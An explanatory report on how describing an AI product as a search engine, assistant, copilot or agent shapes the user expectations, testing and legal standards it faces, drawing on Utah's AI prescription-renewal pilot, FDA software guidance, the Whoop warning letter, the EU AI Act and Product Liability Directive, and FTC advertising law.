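# How product framing shapes which reliability standards an AI system is held to

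## What product framing is and which standards it can change

A product frame is the role a provider gives an AI system through its name, interface, advertising, instructions and terms of use. Many current AI products run on large language models, programs that write text in response to a prompt, and a company can sell the same model as a search engine, an assistant, a copilot or an agent. The choice affects what users expect, what testers measure and which legal category applies. A company whose system makes too many mistakes may be tempted to describe it more modestly instead of improving it, in the hope that people will hold it to a lower standard. The dispute is over whether a more modest description can ever substitute for improving the system.

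### The four frames and how providers convey them

A search engine finds sources for the user to read, while an assistant gives an answer. Answer engines have blurred that boundary by searching the web and writing an answer instead of only listing links. A copilot prepares a draft or a single step, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. An agent takes the action itself. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition by the search researchers Chirag Shah and Ryen White, who describe an agent as a program that takes a user's instructions "to accomplish specific tasks on that user's behalf".

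A product's name is the most visible part of its framing. *Imposing AI* (2025) lists products called Copilot, Companion, Analyst and Assistant, which all evoke office roles, and argues that such metaphors shape how people approach the software. The interface also frames the product, though less visibly. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people using Microsoft's Copilot explained it by analogy with web search, and the search-like messages that followed their prompts probably encouraged the comparison. Advertising makes further claims about what a product can do. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) sorted the advertised uses of AI agents into orchestration, creation and insight, which together cover nearly all office work. Instructions can then narrow the role a product appears to have. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats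 to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, points to GitHub, whose coding tool is also called Copilot. GitHub tells developers that it chose that word over "autopilot", and that they should review generated code before running it.

These carriers can conflict, and in Microsoft's consumer Copilot they differ widely because one kept an old frame after the product moved to a new one. In the terms of use that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) first welcomes the user to "your personal AI companion", but later says that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only" and warns against relying on it for important advice. The terms also make the user "solely responsible" for any actions Copilot takes at the user's request. When people began sharing the entertainment clause online in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing and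 promised to change it, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

By August 2026 the product did much more than search, and its functions covered all four frames under one name. In a transparency note for individual users, Microsoft (2026) describes a Copilot that summarises web pages with links, answers questions and drafts documents. Its Cowork feature sends email and schedules meetings on the user's behalf, with the user approving sensitive actions first.

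### One question about two medicines

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has started using ibuprofen for a sore back and wonders whether the two are safe together. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The same model could produce four quite different responses.

As a search engine, the product returns a list of links. It fails if the trustworthy pages are missing or rank below bad ones. The patient can catch this by opening several pages and noticing that they disagree, which takes effort but no medical training. The patient also bears the harm, and probably much of the blame, because they picked the page.

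When the system is framed as an assistant, it answers the patient directly, so a wrong answer is a failure, and so is a correct answer that leaves out the warning signs of bleeding. Only the patient can catch either mistake, and a patient who could do so would have had little need to ask. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested three products on drug questions in Thai. ChatGPT got every question on adverse effects fully right, while all three did poorly on herbal supplements and on medicines for children. Each category had only four questions, so the ranking of the products means little, but the unevenness matters to a patient who can't tell which category a question falls into. Omissions may be the harder problem. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found Copilot's and Gemini's answers highly accurate overall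 but only moderately complete, and noted that neither product was meant for direct use in clinical care. Patients may ask them anyway, and they are again the ones harmed by a bad answer. Companies use terms like Microsoft's to try to leave patients with the legal risk too.

A copilot drafts the reply for a pharmacist, who approves or corrects it. This changes what counts as a failure. A bad draft that the pharmacist throws away wastes a few minutes and hurts nobody, so the failure that matters is a bad draft that the pharmacist approves. The patient would still suffer the bleeding, but a licensed professional would now have to answer for the decision.

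Researchers can measure how well the pharmacist catches errors. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave pharmacists 91 prescribing-error scenarios. Pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the problems when working alone and 61% with the model, though the differences between the arms of the study were not statistically significant. On dosing errors, they identified 52% alone and 43% with the model. The study had six pharmacists and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old. In a later trial of the same arrangement, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2% and review time fell by about half. So the pharmacist's review of a copilot's output can work very well as a safeguard, or it can work in general but fail on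 one kind of error.

As an agent, the product places the repeat order for both drugs, and the patient receives a delivery notice. The failure is the order itself, which no one reviews before it takes effect. After that, the best chance of catching the error is that a pharmacist notices it when dispensing the drugs or the patient reads the leaflet. The patient bears the physical harm, but who pays for it is much less settled.

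Utah is testing something close to this last version. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. The AI may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and it must check for drug interactions every time.

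*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce, describes the pilot's three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, physicians review only a random sample. The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every decision, so it defended a system meant to become an agent by citing its current role as a copilot.

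### Reliability, capability and the person in between

Judging any of these versions requires separating capability from reliability, which people often confuse. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as average accuracy or success. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does its task under realistic conditions, and how much harm its failures cause.

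Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate the gap between capability and reliability with two agents that both score 60% on capability. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task. A pharmacy could use the first agent by keeping it away from the drugs it gets wrong, but this wouldn't work with the second because it could fail on any drug.

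A model that never erred would make the distinction between accuracy and reliability pointless, because it would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues concede this but argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had climbed.

A system's unreliability matters less when a person approves its output before it takes effect (augmentation) than when the output takes effect directly (automation). Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, since unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when the system only assists a person, but not when it runs by itself. They credit human review for the wide adoption of AI coding tools that were never very reliable.

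In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in roughly six or seven of every hundred requests, the AI would have granted a renewal that a physician would not. The sample is small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The disagreements also didn't necessarily involve injuries, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* puts those reported early in the pilot between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Even so, the same error rate has different consequences in different phases of the pilot. A physician stops the disputed renewals in the first phase, but most would go through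 in the third unless the system escalated them or they were sampled for review.

The assistant fits this scheme badly. It is nominally augmentation, because the patient reads the answer and decides whether to take the pill. But a person at the end of the process is a safeguard only if they can notice the error, and a patient cannot review a claim about warfarin the way a pharmacist can. Rabanser and colleagues classify customer-service chatbots as automation for much the same reason, since no one checks the output before the customer gets it.

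### Three standards that a frame can move

User expectations are the first to shift. In an experiment with 345 participants, Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, compared product search through keywords, AI summaries and a conversational agent. The interface changed what role people thought the AI had, and that role changed how much weight they gave to usefulness, ease and control when judging it. Providers do not fully control these expectations. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a copilot built to teach people better search habits. It avoided giving direct answers, and one participant complained that it should at least "answer a question as effectively as Google would".

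Product framing can also change what a system is tested for. In its transparency note, Microsoft says that performance often means accuracy, but that because Copilot is an "AI-powered assistant", the company defines it more flexibly, as the application doing what users expect. That is sensible for a poem or a slide deck but rather worrying for the warfarin question, since an answer can fully meet the patient's expectations and still be wrong. The definition is also a little circular, because the provider's own framing helped to form those expectations.

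A product's legal category often depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its maker offers it. An AI product needs no waiver to list web pages about warfarin, but it does to renew a warfarin prescription. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. The Utah pilot could go ahead only because the state waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

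### Changing the task or changing the words

Reframing a product sometimes changes what the system does or who checks it, and sometimes changes only the description. Most of the disagreement about framing is over which of these has happened.

A change of label sometimes reflects a real change in how the software works. Weber surveyed 22 systems and found that commercial vendors use "copilot" fairly consistently for products in which the user confirms each step. Their more recent move to "agent" coincides with a move to software that plans and carries out many steps while the user sees only the outcome. Two research prototypes in the survey, one for farm data and one for choosing factory equipment, are exceptions, since they are called copilots although their users see only the final result. The evidence is limited because one person classified all the systems and relied largely on vendors'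 own material.

At the other extreme, a label can name a feature the product doesn't have. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that describing a system as "AI-assisted" raised people's expectations of their own performance but did not improve their actual performance.

One can tell the cases apart by holding the model fixed and checking whether anything changed in what the system may do, who reviews its work, or whether the review happens before or after the work takes effect. Utah's pilot is an odd case by this test, because the Stanford summary calls Doctronic's system an "autonomous" agent even though in the first phase the system drafts and a physician decides. Moving to the third phase would greatly change the safeguards, but the system could still be described the same way.

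The test does not settle everything, because wording can change behaviour. A pharmacist may read a screen labelled "draft" more carefully than one labelled "recommendation", and in that case the label itself is a small safeguard.

Some argue that the maker's declared purpose should set the standard, because no one can build and test a product for every use. Opponents argue that the standard should depend on what the system does and how people can be expected to use it, whatever the maker has declared. A more practical view is that modest framing can make an imperfect system safe to use if it leads people to check the output.

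## The view that the declared purpose should set the standard

A wristband that estimates blood pressure overnight may be accurate enough to show its owner that a hard week of training has raised their blood pressure, but far too inaccurate for choosing a dose of blood-pressure medicine. Nobody can judge whether it is reliable until someone specifies what it is for. Supporters of the declared-purpose view want the maker to do this, because the maker knows what it built and tested and can state the purpose in writing before the first sale. European Union law calls this declared purpose the "intended purpose", and US law calls it the "intended use".

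### The case for letting the maker name the use

No product is reliable for every use. This is obvious with language models, since the same system may draft a birthday speech, compare phone contracts and check two drugs for an interaction. A tester could never cover every possible use. A stated use defines the task, the type of user and the conditions, and a failure rate means little without them. Car engineers already work this way, since the driving-automation levels set by the standards body SAE depend on the role the maker designed a system to play.

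Strict rules also cost money. A company that sells a medical device in the United States may have to register it, notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, follow manufacturing-quality rules and report problems afterwards. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) discusses, among other products, software that plays music to "soothe and relax" people. Requiring the full process for this software would delay it and raise its price but prevent hardly any harm.

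Some critics think this has already happened with more serious software. They argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision-support tools added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and so held back useful products, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has shown little interest in policing general chatbots over single wrong answers. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said of ChatGPT and Google, in remarks to Fox News that Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reprinted. It is hard to know how much harm strict rules have done, because nobody can count the tools companies decided not to build. The argument is also much stronger for a relaxation app than for a drug checker.

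The best part of the case concerns what the buyer learns.

A hospital cannot test drug-interaction software on every pair of medicines. If the maker must state who should use the software, for which patients and with what data, and the law holds the maker to that statement, the hospital knows which uses it can rely on and which are at its own risk. On this version of the view, the maker is held to a lower standard only if it gives up the more demanding use, and a modest description does not excuse bad performance at the task it describes.

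### How US law turns a purpose into a category

Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes a product a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of that definition. One kind, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is software that helps clinicians make decisions. As the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function falls outside the device definition under this provision only if it meets four conditions:

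1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements for a medical purpose.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
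4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two conditions concern the input data. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them remains a device. The third condition concerns who receives the output and how much they still decide themselves. Software that gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments to consider can meet it, but software that replaces or directs the doctor's judgement does not. Doctronic's prescription system in Utah seems to fit this condition better while physicians approve every renewal than it would once they check only a sample.

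The fourth condition connects purpose with reliability most directly. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, which data they used and what clinical studies found. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, and the FDA says time pressure makes people rely more on automated suggestions. At the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a language model can pass if it lets the clinician review the basis for its advice. The condition concerns what clinicians can check, and how many errors they actually catch is a separate empirical question.

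The FDA's examples of software outside the device definition include a tool that lets a clinician enter several drug names and see their known interactions, provided that it also meets the fourth condition. If the company offers the same tool to patients, such as the one on warfarin, it fails the third condition even if the code and error rate are identical, because the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device.

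Here the declared purpose changes the standard for a sound reason. Selling to patients removes the pharmacist's review, so it makes sense to hold the software to a higher standard. In practice the difference may be smaller, because under other policies the FDA doesn't enforce its device requirements for some low-risk patient tools, even though they are legally devices.

The FDA also applies the conditions to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. Calling the whole product a copilot does not determine which of its functions are devices.

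### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued two revised guidances, one on decision support and one on wellness products. Neither changed the statute, and neither is legally binding. The agency reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

The main change for decision support concerned software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software that offered a clinician one specific solution instead of a list of options counted as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). This gave developers a reason to add alternatives that clinicians didn't need. Under the new guidance, a specific output still fails the third condition, but the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing the device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software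 meets the other conditions.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar products:

| Task | Not a device, or a device the FDA leaves alone | A device the FDA oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an antibiotic | Recommends one drug from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicting heart trouble | Estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
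| Summarising a scan | Works from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Ranking treatments from clinical studies | Ranks cancer drugs, supplies the full studies and identifies the closest matches to the patient | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies or identifying the closest matches |

In each pair, the software's classification depends on the data it reads or on whether a clinician has the time and evidence to check its output, not on the product's name or a disclaimer.

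The guidance on the single-answer policy leaves open how a developer should determine that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, though, as Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out. If the developer gets that wrong, the clinician sees one answer and may not know that a reasonable alternative existed. The FDA can also withdraw its discretion for one product or a whole category if it later decides that safety requires regulation, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

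The wellness guidance starts from a different exclusion in the Cures Act, for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. That exclusion is fairly narrow. A table by the Congressional Research Service (2026) shows that physical wellness products, and software whose maker mentions reducing the risk of a chronic disease, depend on enforcement discretion instead.

According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, the FDA warned in September 2025 that blood-pressure devices fell outside its wellness policy, but said four months later that some could fall within it. Under the new policy, a non-invasive wearable may display estimates of blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose if its maker intends them solely for wellness. The maker may not claim clinical accuracy, describe the product as medical grade or offer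 it as a substitute for an authorised device. The product may not refer to specific diseases or prompt specific medical action. The maker must have validated any numbers that resemble those doctors use.

The validation rule holds even products with modest claims to a minimum standard of accuracy. The standard is not demanding, since the maker's own testing can count as validation and the FDA does not review the results before sale. The FDA also warns that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

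Modest claims also restrict the messages a product can show its owner. A wellness wearable may display a notice that seeing a health professional could help, but the notice may not describe the reading as abnormal or name a condition. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure could therefore get a vaguer warning because the maker chose the wellness category.

Wording alone will not get a product into that category. The FDA gives the example of a wearable that estimates blood glucose for people interested in nutrition and carries an explicit warning that diabetics should not use it. The agency accepts this as a wellness claim if the values are validated, but the product still falls outside the policy because its tiny needles pierce the skin.

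### When the claim did not decide: the Whoop letter

Whoop sells fitness wristbands with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After calibration with an ordinary cuff, the feature uses heart rate and blood-flow patterns during sleep to estimate the wearer's blood pressure each morning. Whoop described it as a wellness feature and said it was not for diagnosing or treating anything.

The FDA disagreed, saying in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July that Whoop was selling an unauthorised medical device. It relied on a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, which defines intended use by the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what a company says and how it designs and distributes the product.

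The FDA counted two things against Whoop: its website presented the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", and its app placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. But the FDA mainly argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company calls it. The agency held that Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh this association, and it pointed to evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

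The letter also explained that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves. Delayed treatment could end in a stroke or heart attack, and the wellness label would not reduce that harm.

The "inherently associated" argument is weaker than the argument about harm. Doctors also use pulse and blood oxygen in diagnosis, yet the FDA accepts a product that measures both during exercise and hiking in its 2026 wellness guidance. If any measurement with a diagnostic use made a product a device, very few health trackers could qualify as wellness products.

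Whoop kept the feature running while it argued with the agency. By late June 2026 the FDA had closed the case. It wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", citing both the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The outcome therefore does not show that rewording alone would have been enough, since the product and the FDA's policy had also changed.

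SGB Online reports that Whoop stood by the feature's accuracy and said the FDA had not questioned it. Whoop said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings. The letter was about whether Whoop needed authorisation, the process in which the FDA would normally examine such evidence. How a product is classified can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company checks its reliability.

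### From purpose to duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses purpose more broadly because it covers AI systems in many fields. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the setting and circumstances in which the provider intends it to be used, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material, other statements and technical documentation.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A drug checker sold as medical software would qualify if medical-device law required such an assessment. The second is when the AI has a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and credit.

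Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The consistency requirement means that the system must be reliable as well as capable, although Article 15 sets no minimum level. The provider must include the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Compliance under the Act also depends on what the system is for, so the provider's declared purpose helps determine both whether the accuracy duty applies and how much accuracy is enough.

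Someone other than the original provider can also change a system's purpose. Suppose an employer sets up a general writing assistant, which is not classed as high-risk, to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 the employer takes on the provider's obligations, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. The rule on changed purposes fits the declared-purpose view well, because it makes whoever chose the riskier use responsible for meeting the stricter obligations.

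The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, proposes a strict reading of what counts as a declaration. A provider could not avoid high-risk status merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines would also treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause like the one in Microsoft's terms that describes Copilot as entertainment would be weak protection on this reading.

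The law firm PLMJ argues that this interpretation blurs the Act's line between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The complaint is fair, since Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

The draft also treats human review differently from US medical software law. A person's involvement does not remove high-risk status, because it does not change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the output can take software out of the device category. A company could therefore gain much more under the US rule by describing its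 product as a copilot.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed their start for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

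### Can the maker write its own category?

The main objection is that this approach lets providers choose the standard their own systems must meet. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first assessment of whether its system is high-risk, although national authorities supervise it. Providers have a considerable incentive to choose a lower standard, because a product just outside a regulated category may escape nearly all of the duties that apply just inside it. A company with an unreliable system can then comply either by improving the system or by describing a less demanding use.

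Supporters reply that a declaration is public and that breaking it is expensive. Regulators can compare the terms of use with the advertising, as the FDA did when it quoted Whoop's "medical-grade" claim. They can also threaten seizure, injunctions and fines, as the FDA did in its letter to Whoop. An honest narrow declaration also costs a company sales, since one that sells its drug checker only to clinicians gives up every patient who might have bought it.

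This reply works well against a company that contradicts itself, but it is less convincing when a company's wording is consistently modest and customers use the product for something riskier. A wearable maker could remove every mention of disease, validate its readings and fully follow the FDA's wellness policy, and some people with hypertension would probably still use the readings to decide whether to see a doctor.

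Enforcement is also slower than the reply implies. Whoop kept its feature on the market for nearly a year after the warning letter, and the dispute ended without a seizure or a fine. In Europe, regulators cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties, so nobody knows how severely they will penalize a false declaration.

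## The view that actual function and use should set the standard

Opponents of the declared-purpose view argue that a drug checker that patients predictably use should be safe for patients, even if the maker wrote "for clinicians only" on the download page. They still count the maker's description as evidence of how people are likely to use the product, but they don't think it is enough to set the standard by itself.

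### Why the maker's label is a poor guide

Providers have a strong incentive to choose a lenient category because lawyers can exclude the risky uses in an afternoon, while fixing an unreliable system may take months. These exclusions do not necessarily indicate bad faith, since any cautious lawyer would suggest them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose AI were already using exclusions in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. Carmakers have the same incentive. Widen and Koopman (2021) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* that Tesla avoided stricter Californian oversight by classifying its own software as SAE Level 2, which requires constant human supervision.

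To win sales while limiting its obligations, a company does best to describe its product impressively to customers and modestly to courts and regulators. A competitor that publishes a single honest description is at a disadvantage with both audiences.

An incentive to mislabel does not prove that any particular label is wrong, though, and regulators could respond by checking labels more strictly. The argument from harm is stronger because it applies even when a label is sincere. A wrong answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause the same bleeding whether the company calls its product a companion or a clinical tool. The label matters only if it changes what the patient does, for instance by prompting them to ask a pharmacist first.

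General-purpose systems add a further difficulty, because a purpose can set a standard only if it is specific. A tester can check a system against "estimates blood pressure for wellness" but not against "helps with everyday tasks." Bertuzzi notes that intended purpose is a normal concept in product-safety law but an awkward fit for general-purpose systems. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user decides on the specific use of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and so defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider intends. DLA Piper's position may be fair to an employer who turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a sore back can't be expected to validate it.

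The use-based view still partly has this problem, since a system with a thousand uses might need a thousand standards. Its advantage is that a provider can observe how people use a product after launch. A company whose logs show that users regularly ask about medication knows about that use, regardless of its terms of service.

### The EU's defect test for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), puts much of this view into law. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Article 4 counts software as a product, and the directive's explanatory recitals specify that this includes AI systems, even those used through the cloud.

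Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is "entitled to expect", or less safe than the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed bear on framing:

- the product's presentation, including its labelling, design and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the specific needs of its intended users
- any failure of a product to prevent damage, if preventing damage is its very purpose

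The court asks what the public at large may expect, so one patient's unusual trust in chatbots does not raise the standard. The test also concerns safety, not usefulness, so a chatbot is not defective just because it writes bad speeches.

The way a company presents a product can raise the standard it is held to. If a company sells its chatbot as a drug-interaction checker, the product's purpose is arguably to prevent damage, like the smoke alarm's in the recitals, and a missed interaction counts towards a finding of defect. The same model sold without medical claims would not face that test.

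Lowering the standard through presentation is much harder. According to the recitals, reasonably foreseeable use covers the use the maker describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect.

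If a company sells a chatbot for recipes but it also answers questions about warfarin, some people will ask them, and a notice that the chatbot is only for cooking will do little to justify a lower standard on medicines. The company has a much better claim to that lower standard if it makes the chatbot decline such questions, because that changes what the product does.

The European Commission's original proposal was slightly more explicit about misuse. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces a draft article that listed foreseeable "use and misuse", whereas the final Article 7 mentions only use, and misuse appears in the recitals instead. Recitals guide courts in interpreting the articles but are not binding on their own, so a defendant might try to use the change in its defence.

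Article 15 of the directive also prevents a company from limiting this liability by contract, so a clause making the user solely responsible would not defeat an injured patient's claim. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the company owes, so if a copilot drafts a dangerous reply and a pharmacist approves it, the copilot's maker cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the pharmacist. The maker could still argue that software designed for expert review was not defective.

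A patient would normally find it very hard to prove that a language model is defective. Article 9 requires a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company may rebut the presumption.

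The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so people cannot claim under it for bad tax advice or a biased ranking of CVs. The withdrawal of a separate AI Liability Directive left other gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the case for a new attempt.

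A more basic uncertainty is whether a chatbot's answer falls within the directive at all, because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, under the old directive, that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its product is comparable. A patient could reply that a person wrote the column, whereas the chatbot generates its answer by running, and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

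The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed the date from 9 December. For a chatbot already on sale, the relevant date may be that of its next major update, because the recitals treat a substantial modification as a new release.

Each member state must also write the rules into its own law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to the blogger Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

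The national versions differ too. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep the development-risk defence, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland's draft does not include this defence.

### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

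The AI Act applies a related idea more narrowly. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both such misuse and the intended use. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to anticipate misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

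The Act therefore combines the two views. The declared purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems must then also plan for foreseeable misuse. Providers whose systems are not classed as high-risk do not have this duty. The European Commission's draft guidelines would close part of this gap for broadly marketed systems. EU platform law is based more directly on function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law in August 2026.

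### The overall impression of an advertisement

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, including deceptive advertising. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC looks at the overall impression of an advertisement, which can be false even if every sentence in it is true. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as people who are ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

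Fine print usually cannot correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A qualification has to be prominent and clear enough to change the impression the headline gives.

The test also has limits. It allows puffery, vague praise that nobody takes literally. And because it depends on the impression a company creates, a company that promises little will usually pass, however unreliable its product. The EU's defect test is stricter on this point because it considers foreseeable use even when the advertising is modest.

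### A chatbot advertised for everything

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as "help with anything", but its terms, like Microsoft's for Copilot, warn against relying on it for important advice. A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the chatbot says yes, and the patient ends up in hospital with a bleed.

In the United States, the slogan alone might count as puffery. An advertisement showing someone asking about their medicines would be much harder to defend, because it implies that the answers are good enough to act on, and a sentence deep in the terms is unlikely to change that impression. The FTC could order the company to change its advertising before the chatbot had hurt anyone. But the patient could not sue under the FTC Act and would need another law to get compensation.

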